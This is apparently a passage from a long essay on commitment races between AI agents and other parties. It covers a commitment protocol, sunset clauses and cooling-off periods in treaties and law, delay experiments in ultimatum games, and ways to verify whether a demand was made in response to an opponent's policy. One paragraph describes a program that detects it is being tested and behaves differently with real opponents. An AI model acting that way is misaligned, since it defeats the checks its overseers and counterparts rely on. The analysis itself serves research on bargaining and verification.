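So far the protocol has avoided a crash, but A and B are still carrying out demands they chose with almost no thought. In the example, B notices 37 seconds into the race that both could stop, with B declaring A the braver driver and paying A 1 unit. A would then get 11 instead of 10, and B would get −1 instead of −20.

The first three rules don't allow this, because A would have to withdraw before B was bound to the deal, and B could then dare. Under the fourth rule, B publishes the deal as a new tentative commitment, due to bind at 1:37, and permits A's decision at 1:01 to depend on it. A seals "withdraw if B keeps the new commitment". If B goes through with the deal, both drivers stop.

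A may use its right to refuse such permission, even though permission seems to be a favour, because a party that can't condition on the other's later choices is harder to pressure. The right also lets A hold out for better terms. Stopping saves the two drivers 20 units between them, so any payment from B to A of up to 20 leaves neither worse off. If B pays nothing, A ends up 10 units ahead of B. If B pays the full 20, A ends up 50 ahead, compared with 30 when A dares and B swerves. So bargaining can make first place worth less than before or considerably more.

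Close to the deadline, A might refuse B's last offer in the hope of a better one that B no longer has time to make. The paper suggests that the protocol stop taking new offers some time before the deadline and require a short wait before anyone refuses one, so that both sides know which offer is the last. Permissions can also form loops, in which two decisions depend on each other. To prevent this, a party that lets an earlier commitment depend on its own would give up the ability to depend on anything between the two. The paper leaves open whether this is enough when many commitments are linked.

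### Weak points of the protocol

The most basic weakness is the race to be first, which the protocol keeps on purpose. It is meant to have a single race at the very start, after which speed no longer matters. In the division of 100, if A and B both publish demands for 60 and A is first, B does best to withdraw if A keeps its demand, which leaves A with 60 and B with 40. But A could have demanded 99, and B would then have settled for 1. Since withdrawing carries no penalty, rushing to publish a huge demand is also safer than in an ordinary race.

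The sealed decisions make this harder to fix. B could deter a demand for 99 if A knew that B would probably refuse it, but the second rule stops B from proving this to A before the deadline. B would have to publish its rule for refusing unfair demands early enough for it to bind before A's demand. A designer could instead treat all commitments published in the same week as simultaneous and draw lots for their order. That would remove the advantage of publishing earlier in the week, but large demands would still be rewarded.

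The author considers commitments made outside the system the hardest problem. If both parties use the protocol, demand 60 and are equally likely to come first, each averages 50. A party that binds itself elsewhere, and makes sure the other finds out in time, gets 60 for certain. The author proposes persuading a few of the most important parties to join, letting others follow, and then penalising anyone who commits by other means. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 10 units. Imposing it would be a burden, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others, and members could detect a commitment made through a rival smart contract far more easily than one backed by a party's reputation. The author adds that parties will accept the protocol more readily before they know who stands to gain from it. The protocol itself has no way to enforce this adoption plan.

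Another reader of the proposal doubted that A should want to join, because A would be better off with a real commitment than with one that B could talk it out of. A defender replied that B can't force A to withdraw, and that A would almost always keep its commitment because B can still back out after it binds. This reply holds if B avoids the weakly dominated choice, but A has little reason to rely on it if B seems reckless.

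B could use a proxy to get around the secrecy rule. It could announce publicly that it will keep its commitment, and pay an agent with a record of honesty to seal that decision on its behalf. Because the agent never reveals how it made the seal, nobody can prove that they know the decision, and so nobody can cancel the commitment. B's announcement is then as credible as the agent. In the Chicken example, A gives way if it thinks the chance that the announcement is true is above 27%. The paper leaves this problem unsolved and invites solutions from readers.

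A reputation for ruthlessness can have the same effect without a proxy. Each time B and the other driver both keep their commitments, B gets −100 instead of −20, a loss of 80. Each time B's reputation makes the other driver give way, B gains 30, so three such gains outweigh the loss from one crash. The paper considers making all parties anonymous, or erasing the identity of anyone who behaves ruthlessly, but finds a flaw in both. Anonymity would also destroy the good reputations that help parties cooperate. And if only ruthless parties lost their identities, a new identity would be a sign of ruthlessness and would frighten opponents just as the old one had.

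## Expiry dates and cooling-off periods

The Boomerang protocol is only a proposal, but governments have put time limits on commitments for more than a century. A sunset clause ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties renew it. A cooling-off period makes a party wait before it starts a war, files a claim or completes a purchase.

### Why a short term can be easier to accept

Most treaties are temporary, even though permanent commitments look more credible. In the random sample that Koremenos drew for her book on treaty design, just over half of environmental agreements and over 80% of economic ones have an end date.

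Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, attributes expiry dates to states' uncertainty about how the benefits of cooperation will be divided, even when they agree that it is worthwhile. A short term lets them commit now, learn how the agreement works, and renegotiate the division when the term ends. This works less well if outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons, because a bad year is then weak evidence that the terms are bad.

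Koremenos's main example of an agreement with an end date is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also studied a random sample of agreements and found that end dates were more common where uncertainty was greater and where states were more averse to risk.

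A two-year example shows the trade-off between fixing terms and renegotiating them. A and B can cooperate on a project that yields 100 units a year, which they split evenly in the first year. If they sign for two years, there is a probability s that the same terms would make one of them gain 110 units in the second year and the other lose 10. The loser would then leave, and the project would end before they could agree on new terms. If they instead sign for one year and renegotiate, each party loses 5 units to the talks, which fail 10% of the time. When the talks succeed, they split the second year's 100 units evenly.

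| Chance that the terms turn lopsided (s) | Open-ended agreement | One-year term | One-year term, if both manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| 25% | 87.5 | 90 | 85 |
| 40% | 80 | 90 | 85 |

The figures are each party's average over both years. The one-year term is better once s exceeds 20%.

The last column allows for manoeuvring before the expiry date. Suppose either party can spend 5 units on stockpiles or publicity to shift the new split from 50-50 to 60-40 in its favour. Each gains by doing so whatever the other does. If both do it, the split stays even and each has wasted 5 units, so the short term is worthwhile only if s exceeds 30%. The sunset clause could also set the date for another commitment race, in which both parties lock in demands for 60 before the talks and do even worse.

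The original commitment also weakens as its end date approaches. If a party would gain 10 units by cheating in the final weeks and lose only the chance of a renewed agreement worth 50, it does better to cheat when renewal is less than 20% likely.

A deadline can shift bargaining power too. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) studied a game in which a proposer can keep improving an offer that the responder has rejected. Without a deadline, the responder in theory gets nearly everything, because the proposer would always rather improve the offer than end up with nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can save its real offer for the last moment, and in theory gets nearly everything. Actual players reached much less extreme divisions, but tended to settle near the deadline.

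The two sides may also disagree about how long the term should be and have to bargain over it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow more powerful gives something up by accepting an agreement that is hard to leave. A rising state should therefore prefer an early end date, and a declining state a later one.

Agreements can also allow for learning without a fixed end date. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model agreements that either side can leave at any moment, where one side is favoured but nobody knows which until disputes arise. Such an agreement lasts until one side is sufficiently convinced that it is the loser, which may be earlier or later than is best for the two together. For commercial contracts, *Contracting on Time* (2005) finds that a perpetual contract with advance notice of termination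 can encourage investment as efficiently as a series of constantly renegotiated fixed-term contracts. Requiring notice avoids a single end date that both sides can prepare for, although either side can still threaten to give notice.

### New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It came into force on 5 February 2011. Article XIV set a term of ten years and allowed the parties to extend it by up to five years.

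New START's first expiry date led to the kind of manoeuvring in the example. Russia offered in 2019 to extend the treaty without conditions. The Trump administration wanted China to join the talks, and later offered a short extension in return for a freeze on all warheads, including types the treaty didn't cover. Russia accepted a one-year freeze in principle in October 2020, but the two sides disagreed about how to verify it. The Biden administration took office 16 days before the treaty was due to lapse and agreed to the full five-year extension, which took effect two days before the deadline. Holding out gained the United States nothing, though it might have if Trump had won the election.

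In 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START by five years, using up the only extension the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after expiry if the United States did the same. The two governments had not made this offer binding when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

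The end date doesn't fully explain the collapse. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia tied its suspension to American support for Ukraine. But the date changed what each government had to do to escape the limits. A government has to give notice and take the blame to leave an open-ended treaty, but it can let one with a sunset clause lapse by failing to agree on a successor.

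Suppose each of two governments has a 50% chance of being keen on a treaty, a 30% chance of being lukewarm and a 20% chance of wanting to leave, independently of the other. If lukewarm governments neither withdraw nor work for a renewal, an open-ended treaty survives 64% of the time and an expiring one only 25%. A designer who wants an expiry date mainly to prompt a review could instead have the commitment continue past that date unless a party objects.

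### The Iran nuclear agreement

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers had many end dates. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the agreement and set the timetable for the UN's own measures. The main terms were to end as follows:

| Term | Duration |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on conventional arms transfers | 5 years |
| UN restrictions on missile-related transfers | 8 years |
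| Limit of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| The simplified procedure for restoring UN sanctions | 10 years |
| Limits on uranium (300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%) | 15 years |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Staggered expiry dates keep an agreement's limits from all ending on the same day. In the Iran nuclear agreement, they also gave opponents an argument long before the nuclear limits were due to end. President Trump called the sunset provisions unacceptable when he withdrew the United States in May 2018, although he also objected that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's regional activities. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. A change of government can end an agreement well before its expiry date. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, includes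 this risk in a model of international negotiations.

Under the snapback procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran, a participant could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia and China couldn't use their own vetoes to protect Iran. This made the threat of renewed sanctions credible, but the procedure was due to end on 18 October 2025.

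Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August, 51 days before that date. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without those conditions, but only four of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

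A threat that expires gives its holder a reason to carry it out before the expiry date. Suppose restored sanctions are worth 10 units to the three governments and a new agreement is worth 30. If they let the threat expire, they get the 30 only if Iran later agrees without facing it. Restoring sanctions is therefore the better choice if they think the chance of such an agreement is below 1/3. Extending the threat for as long as talks continued would have removed this pressure, but it would also have let either side gain time by dragging out the talks.

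Iran, Russia and China maintained that the three European governments had no right to use the procedure, and declared on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had ended. The European governments regarded the restored sanctions as binding. Parties can therefore disagree about whether a commitment is still in force even when it has published terms and an exact end date.

### Waiting before a war, a lawsuit or a purchase

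A sunset clause takes effect at the end of a commitment, whereas a cooling-off period comes before an irreversible step. The tentative period proposed for artificial agents also comes before such a step, but cooling-off periods in diplomacy and law usually apply to carrying out a threat or completing a deal rather than to making a commitment.

In 1913 and 1914, the American Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan negotiated about thirty treaties for handling disputes that diplomacy failed to settle. A commission of five would investigate and report, normally within a year. Neither government could start hostilities before the report, but each could then do as it liked, so the parties didn't need to agree on what was fair.

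Article 12 of the League of Nations Covenant applied a similar rule to all members. They had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the decision. The Council had six months to report, so the delay could last nine months.

Waiting rules can favour a party that uses the time to prepare. Italian and Ethiopian forces clashed at Walwal in December 1934, and Ethiopia took the dispute to the League. Italy spent much of the next ten months moving troops to East Africa, then invaded. Within days of the invasion, a League committee found that Italy had broken Article 12, but sanctions did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia. Bryan's original plan had also barred military build-ups during the investigation, but most of his treaties omitted this ban.

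The record of these rules is hard to interpret. The states that signed Bryan's treaties were mostly unlikely to fight the United States anyway, and Germany never signed one. Governments rarely used the commissions. The best-known case came in 1992, when a commission under the treaty with Chile set compensation for the 1976 murders in Washington of a former Chilean ambassador and his colleague. In 1925, Greece halted an invasion of Bulgaria when the League's Council told it to, but pressure from the great powers explains that at least as well as the waiting rule does.

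Investment treaties use shorter delays. A foreign investor with a complaint against a government often has to seek a settlement for three to six months before starting arbitration. Tribunals have disagreed about whether this requirement is binding. In *Biwater Gauff v. Tanzania* (2008), the tribunal treated a six-month period as procedural and let the case proceed. In *Murphy v. Ecuador* (2010), another tribunal refused to hear a claim because the investor hadn't waited, but the company then started a new arbitration and eventually won. The waiting period is a weak commitment if tribunals may waive it. It is also unclear how many disputes the delay settles, since those settled before a claim is filed often leave no public record.

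Consumer law gives some buyers time to cancel after they agree to a purchase. An American who buys something from a door-to-door seller generally has three business days to cancel, and an EU consumer who buys online generally has 14 days. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to such rules for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) and found that customers rarely cancel. In the paper's subtitle, he describes the American rules as an experiment in "illusory consumer protection".

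A cooling-off period may work even if few buyers cancel, because sellers who expect cancellations may put less pressure on buyers in the first place. If so, complaints about pressure should fall after a law introduces the right to cancel. But cancellations may also be rare because buyers forget the right or find it awkward to use, in which case sellers have no reason to change. Counting cancellations can't distinguish between these two explanations.

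### What delay does in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of the ultimatum game give more direct evidence about how waiting affects people who have received an unfair offer. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) put 168 students in pairs and had each pair divide 10 euros. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer. The others saw it, spent about 10 minutes on a questionnaire, and then decided.

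Without the delay, responders accepted none of the 1-euro offers and 16% of the 2-euro offers. After the delay, responders accepted 66% and 75%. The content of the questionnaire made no difference, whether it asked about favourite colours or social justice, or set problems like those in an intelligence test. Only 42 responders took part in each condition, and not all of them received low offers, so the percentages are based on few decisions.

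Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a larger test online with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer an even split of 10 units or keep 8 and offer 2. Responders answered, then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. In one version each unit was worth one euro in cash, and in the other it was a lottery ticket with an average value of one euro and a small chance of winning 500 euros.

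| Payment | Refused 2 at first | Refused 2 a day later | Proposer's average from offering 2, at first | The same, a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 42.6% | 39.4% | 4.60 | 4.85 |
| Lottery tickets | 27.7% | 20.5% | 5.79 | 6.36 |

The change was statistically significant only for lottery tickets, where 11 people switched from refusing to accepting and 3 switched the other way. With cash, 9 switched to accepting and 6 to refusing. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, although the tickets were worth no more than the cash on average.

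Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer refusals after a delay, but delay made no difference in an investment game, where people can reward trust. Espinosa and Kovářík (2015), in *Prosocial behavior and gender*, reanalysed Grimm and Mengel's data. In one condition, responders decided twice and refused less often the second time. When Espinosa and Kovářík compared immediate with delayed decisions, the effect appeared only in men, but those two conditions included just 19 and 26 women.

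*Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues, 2014) describes the results of eight earlier studies as mixed and notes that asking people to reconsider can itself make them change their answers. In the paper's own experiment, 204 students each responded to 64 offers after enforced waits of 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds. Longer waits made people less likely to accept 40% of the money and had no significant effect on their response to worse offers. This shows that more time doesn't always make people more accepting, but it doesn't contradict the studies with longer delays, because a few seconds may be too short for anger to fade.

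### Calmer judgement or easier exploitation

Fewer refusals mean fewer breakdowns, but they can also make low offers more profitable. At the acceptance rates in Grimm and Mengel's delayed condition, a proposer would earn about 6 euros on average by offering 1 or 2, and at most 5 from an even split. Grimm and Mengel calculate that the most profitable offer fell from 5 euros to 1. After the delay, responders refused offers of 1 euro only 34% of the time, well below the 44% that graded acceptance requires.

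In the experiment by Oechssler and colleagues, responders paid in cash still refused offers of 2 often enough after a day's delay, at 39.4% against the required 37.5%. Responders paid in lottery tickets refused less often than required even before the delay, and their refusal rate fell further after it.

The reasons people gave fit either reading. Of the 11 who changed their minds and accepted lottery tickets, 9 said something like "two lottery tickets are better than none". That may be calm good sense, but an easily exploited best responder would reason the same way. People who had received unfair offers still reported feeling much angrier when they made their final decision than people who had received fair ones. Neo and colleagues found that delay was associated with greater satisfaction, but that more satisfied people were more likely to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea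 that people simply calm down and accept.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by varying how the low offer arises. If delay improves judgement, people should accept low offers made at random or by mistake more often, but still refuse deliberately greedy ones. If delay only weakens resistance, they should accept both kinds more often.

Another test is to let proposers learn about the delay over many rounds. Oechssler and colleagues kept it secret from proposers, so their experiment couldn't show whether a known waiting period leads to worse offers. Grimm and Mengel's proposers did know, and their offers were somewhat lower, but they played only once. If offers keep falling until responders earn less than they would without the delay, the waiting period is helping proposers instead of responders. Researchers could also ask responders, before they see any offer, whether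 they would rather have the delay. Their choices would show whether they expect it to improve their decisions or weaken their resolve.

Until such evidence exists, a designer can avoid much of the risk by choosing what the waiting period applies to. B can wait a day before making a demand, when haste or anger might make it ask for too much. It should settle its rule for refusing unfair offers in advance, so that it doesn't reconsider the rule during a later delay.

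## Checking whether a commitment was made in response to one's own policy

B might want its rule for refusing to depend on why A made an unfair demand. Suppose A has committed to demanding 80 of the 100 units. If A would have demanded 80 from anyone, refusing only causes a breakdown, and B loses the remaining 20. If A chose 80 because it expected B to yield, a policy of refusal would have prevented the demand. The two cases can look identical from outside.

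### What it means for a demand to be independent

A commitment is policy-independent if its maker would have made it whatever the other party's policy was. To assess whether A's demand is independent, B has to work out what A would have demanded if B's policy had been different. Suppose A demands 80. The demand is independent if A would have demanded 80 even from a party that always refuses, and dependent if A would have asked that party for only 50.

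Dependence doesn't always favour refusal. A spiteful party might demand 80 from those who yield and 90 from those who refuse, and B would gain nothing by refusing it. The calculations below assume that a known policy of refusal would have lowered a dependent demand to 50. (A later section covers two narrower kinds of independence, which concern how demands change when the parties have a fallback.)

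Imagining a different policy for B is difficult if B is a fixed computer program. If the program yields, the statement "B's program refuses" is mathematically false. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires agents to reason about such impossible suppositions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, which is an ordinary possibility.

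Schwarz's version is also easier to check, because B can write a second program that refuses and see how A treats it. B still has to decide what else to change besides the refusal. If A recognises programs by B's developer and expects them to yield, its response to a refusing program by another developer will mislead B.

### Observation, prediction and shared reasoning

The most direct way for A's demand to depend on B's policy is for A to observe the policy before committing, either by reading it or by seeing B give way to others. Observation often leaves a record, such as a log of who opened a file and when.

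A may instead have predicted B's policy without any contact with B, perhaps by simulating B. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the example of Omega, an almost perfect predictor that threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless its victim pays $100. If Omega threatens only people it expects to pay, those who would refuse almost never receive the threat.

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives "insane recommendations" in blackmail cases. A victim who has already received the threat may only lose by refusing. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to turn oneself into someone who ignores threats, yet irrational to ignore a particular threat that one knows the other side will carry out. On either view, B can gain from a policy of refusal if it adopts the policy before A decides whether to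 threaten B.

A's demand can also depend on B's policy through shared reasoning, even if neither has observed or simulated the other. Suppose A and B are copies of one system, which concludes that the second mover should yield. A moves first and demands 80, and B gives in. If the system had concluded that the second mover should refuse, A would have demanded 50.

B can't assume that all capable agents are linked in this way. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, by DiGiovanni, argues that two AIs with the same decision theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. He finds it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, whose members can use their similarity to predict each other accurately, but not to predict outsiders.

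### When refusing pays

If B yields to a demand for 80, it gets 20. Suppose instead that B is known to refuse all such demands. If A is dependent, meaning it sets its demand in response to B's policy, it will ask for only half, and B will get 50. If A is independent, it will still demand 80, and B will refuse and get nothing. Let p be the probability that A is dependent. Refusing then gives B 50p on average, which is more than the 20 it gets by yielding if p is above 0.4.

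B could also test each demand and refuse only those flagged as dependent. Let d be the probability that the test detects a dependent demand. If A makes a dependent demand for 80, it gets 80 × (1 − d) on average, compared with 50 from an even split. A therefore does better with the even split once d exceeds 0.375. Deterring a demand for 99 requires d above about 0.495.

Suppose the test detects 80% of dependent demands and wrongly flags 20% of independent ones. If p is 0.4, B averages 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 29.6. The table compares this with other policies.

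| B's policy towards a demand for 80 | From a dependent A | From an independent A | Average if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always refuse | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Graded acceptance, without a test | 50 | just under 12.5 | just under 27.5 |
| Refuse every flagged demand | 50 | 16 | 29.6 |
| Refuse 47% of flagged demands | 50 | 18.1 | 30.9 |
| Perfect knowledge | 50 | 20 | 32 |

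Graded acceptance does almost as well as the test because it refuses just over 37.5% of demands for 80, which is also enough to deter a dependent A. B gets only about 2 units more with the test, because B then refuses fewer independent demands. If the test flagged more than 37.5% of independent demands, B would do better to use graded acceptance instead. B does best by combining the two and refusing only some of the flagged demands. Since the test catches 80% of dependent demands, refusing 47% of flagged demands is enough to make a demand for 80 unprofitable for a dependent A.

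B's estimate of p is likely to be poor. DiGiovanni points out that an AI forecasting another's strategy may have to extrapolate from decisions the other made when the stakes were much lower, based on beliefs it has since revised. Testing makes the exact value of p matter less. Refusing every flagged demand works better for B than always yielding if p is above about 0.12, and better than always refusing if p is below 1.

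These benefits come from deterrence, so A has to know about the test before it commits. If a dependent A doesn't know and demands 80, B gets nothing when it catches A, and B's average falls to 11.2. A test too weak to deter anyone also hurts B. With d = 0.3 and the same rate of false alarms, B averages 15.2, less than it would get by always yielding.

B must also bind itself to act on the result. If the test deters every dependent demand, every demand for 80 that B receives is independent, so every alarm is false. B would then gain 20 by ignoring the alarm. If A can foresee that B will do so, the test deters nobody.

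### What different kinds of evidence can prove

No single kind of evidence covers all three routes by which a demand can depend on B's policy.

| Evidence | Observation | Prediction | Shared reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated, sealed demand | Ruled out if B adopted its policy later | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Training records | Can show whether A learned from B's past behaviour | Can show whether A learned from similar parties | Can reveal a common origin |
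| Running A's program against altered policies | Detects a program that responds to what it reads | Detects a program that makes its own predictions | Says little |
| An inspector's report on A's design | Depends on complete access logs | Can reveal whether the designers modelled B | Can compare the two designs |

#### Sealed and dated demands

A commit-reveal scheme lets A prove that it had chosen a demand by a certain date while keeping the demand secret until later. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly find another text that produces it, or work backwards from the string to a text they can't guess. The scheme has three steps:

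1. A writes down its demand and a long random number, and calculates the hash of the two together.
2. A publishes the hash somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a blockchain.
3. Later, A reveals the demand and the random number. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

Without the random number, B could calculate the hash of every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

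The scheme shows that A wrote down the demand no later than the publication date. If B adopted its policy after that date, A can't have observed the policy before writing the demand, but might still have predicted it. A could also seal two demands, for 50 and 80, and reveal whichever suits it after learning B's policy. The parties therefore need a registry that allows each only one sealed demand.

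B could also rule out observation by sealing its own policy until A has committed. But a hidden policy of refusal deters only opponents who can predict it.

#### Training records

If A is an AI system, its developer could show what data it learned from and when training ended. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose ways to check a developer's training records. Models temporarily fit recently seen data unusually well, and one method uses this to help a verifier detect whether a particular item was in the training data.

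Training records can't show what A read after training ended, when an operator might have added the single instruction "demand 80 from B". Also, a system that has never encountered B may have predicted B's policy from seeing thousands of similar parties concede.

#### Running the other program

B can submit one version of itself that yields and another that refuses, to see whether A's program treats them differently. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes that parties can read each other's code precisely, and leaves weaker forms of access to future work. One assumption DiGiovanni would like to relax or understand better is that parties can verify how a commitment would have responded to other commitments.

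If A's program is too complex to analyse, B can only test how it responds to a sample of altered versions of B's policy. Suppose A would lower its demand in response to 1 in 10 of them. Testing 5 at random has a 41% chance of revealing that A's demand depends on B's policy, which is just enough to deter a demand for 80. Testing 20 raises the chance to 88%.

A program that treats everyone alike may still have been chosen because of B's expected policy. DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two people's AI assistants each choose one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get nothing.

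Each person thinks the other is likely to submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot unless it meets a program that never gives way. Each therefore submits a program that never gives way, and the meeting doesn't happen. An inspector would find that both programs ignore their opponents, but each owner chose that program hoping the other side would yield. If the other program will either yield or never give way, a program that never gives way is the better choice once the chance that the other will yield exceeds a third.

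A program may also detect that B is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A program with this ability could appear independent by demanding 80 from every altered version of B, yet still give way to real opponents that refuse.

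#### Inspectors and secure hardware

An inspector trusted by both sides could read A's design files and report only whether A's designers had modelled B. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September 2026 might be able to do this for those companies' systems, if given access to the design records.

Letting B inspect the files directly could expose weaknesses, like the army's weak point in the earlier example. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, discuss what happens when parties can choose whether to disclose verifiable information. In many models, parties with favourable information reveal it, so others assume the worst about those who stay silent. In the end everyone acts as if all the information were public, which game theorists call unraveling.

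If B yields to independent demands, an independent A has a reason to prove its independence, so B could treat silence as a sign of dependence. But that inference can fail if disclosing proof has a downside for A or if B doesn't know whether A has any. Suppose 30% of independent parties have no proof, and dependent parties can't fake it. If B refuses everyone who stays silent, and p is still 0.4, B averages 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 20 = 28.4.

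Secure hardware can provide another kind of attestation. Some processors sign a statement identifying the software they are running, which could prove that the program doing the bargaining is the one A registered. But in 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from such processors. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which A would have if it owned the servers.

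*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, according to the paper. Even if B could fully verify what A's developers did, it would still have to infer why they did it.

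### The danger of looking first

A party that checks can get a worse offer as a result. In DiGiovanni's example, A registers its program on a trusted server, where B can read it before choosing its own. Looking suggests that B plans to adapt to A's demands, so A has a reason to add a clause that demands more from anyone who looks first. If A can't do this, it could monitor the server and lock in a high demand once B has looked.

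B may therefore prefer not to look. Suppose A will demand 80 if B looks. Committing to demand 50 without looking is then better for B if the chance that A leaves B 50 is more than 40%.

A safer approach is for B to commit to its rule for refusing before it looks. If A demands 80 from those who look and 50 from those who don't, A's demand depends on B's policy, and B can treat these terms as evidence of that when it applies its rule. DiGiovanni adds that A might be able to detect whether B's choice of program depended on A's demands, not just whether B looked. If A can detect this and B chose its rule beforehand, A has less reason to penalise B for looking.

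### Demands inherited from a designer

A may have inherited its demand from someone who foresaw B's policy. Suppose a system built in 2024 demands 80 from everyone, and a dated seal proves that nobody has changed it since. If its designer chose 80 because they expected later systems like B to yield, the demand still depends on B's policy through that prediction.

Similarly, a company may send a clerk who has no authority to negotiate. The clerk's terms don't depend on what the customer says, but the company may have sent such a clerk because it expects customers to give up. B therefore has to ask what the company would have done if customers refused.

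A demand can also depend on other parties' policies without anyone predicting them. Suppose companies try various designs and keep the most profitable. A design that demands 80 out of 100 earns more than one that asks for half, provided that more than 62.5% of the parties it meets yield and the rest refuse. Such designs then spread because parties give in to them, even if nobody planned it.

In such cases, B's own policy may have almost no effect. If a designer looks only at how 1,000 parties behave on average, a refusal by B alone won't change the demand, and B gets nothing by refusing. But if one developer supplies the policy for 600 of those parties and has them all refuse, a demand for 80 will bring in an average of 32 instead of 80. A developer that sets the policy for many systems therefore has more reason to make them refuse than a single party has to refuse on its own.

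### Ignorance as a tactic

An exception for opponents who didn't know B's policy gives them a reason to stay ignorant of it, as an earlier section showed. Here, A could avoid reading the policy, lock in 80 and later prove that it never looked, gaining 30 units over an even split.

B can ask whether A would still have avoided learning B's policy if B also refused uninformed demands. If not, A's ignorance depends on B's policy, even though the size of A's demand doesn't. Evidence that A knew B was lenient toward uninformed demands before A stopped looking would support that conclusion. But A might have guessed that B would be lenient, which would leave no record.

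B can remove the reward without establishing A's motive. It can use graded acceptance for any demand that someone could have made in the hope that B would yield, including demands made in deliberate ignorance, and yield unconditionally only when nobody could have had that hope. For example, swerving to avoid a falling boulder doesn't make future rockfalls more likely. The drawback is that B averages just under 12.5 units instead of 20 from parties whose ignorance was innocent.

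### Whether "I never yield" mirrors "I always threaten"

Some people argue that a commitment never to yield and a commitment always to threaten are symmetrical, because each tries to make the other side adapt. The earlier blackmailer, A, gains 30 if the victim, B, pays, but loses 10 by carrying out the threat. Suppose B loses 40 if A carries it out. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B never yields | B yields only to those who always threaten |
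|---|---|---|
| **A always threatens** | −10, −40 | 30, −30 |
| **A threatens only if B would yield to it** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

As calculated earlier, always threatening benefits A if the chance that B will yield is above 25%. If the chance that A's policy depends on B's is also above 25%, B does better by never yielding than by yielding to those who always threaten. So knowing that each policy is an attempt to influence the other doesn't settle who should give way.

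However, the two policies have different effects when many parties adopt them. Two parties that never yield and never threaten leave each other alone, while two that always threaten and never yield each lose 50 from carrying out their own threat and suffering the other's. A party that never yields loses nothing until someone threatens it, whereas one that always threatens loses 10 whenever a victim refuses. These differences favour refusal as a general policy, although they don't help a victim whose blackmailer is already committed.

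When A and B divide 100, they have no option equivalent to leaving each other alone. Refusing anything below 50 amounts to demanding 50, and A can likewise describe its demand for 60 as a refusal to accept less. If A would have asked a firmer B for less, and B would have asked a firmer A for less, each can truthfully say that the other's demand depends on how firm it expected them to be. If both refuse for that reason, they get nothing. They still need a fairness standard that both accept to choose between the two demands.

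## Agreeing a less harmful fallback in case commitments clash

Two parties who can't agree on a fairness standard can still agree to limit the damage their disagreement does. Suppose A insists on 60 of 100 units, B insists on 50, and a clash destroys everything. They could agree that if their demands clash, they will destroy only 80 units and take 10 each. Neither has to change its view of what is fair, and both prefer 10 units to nothing.

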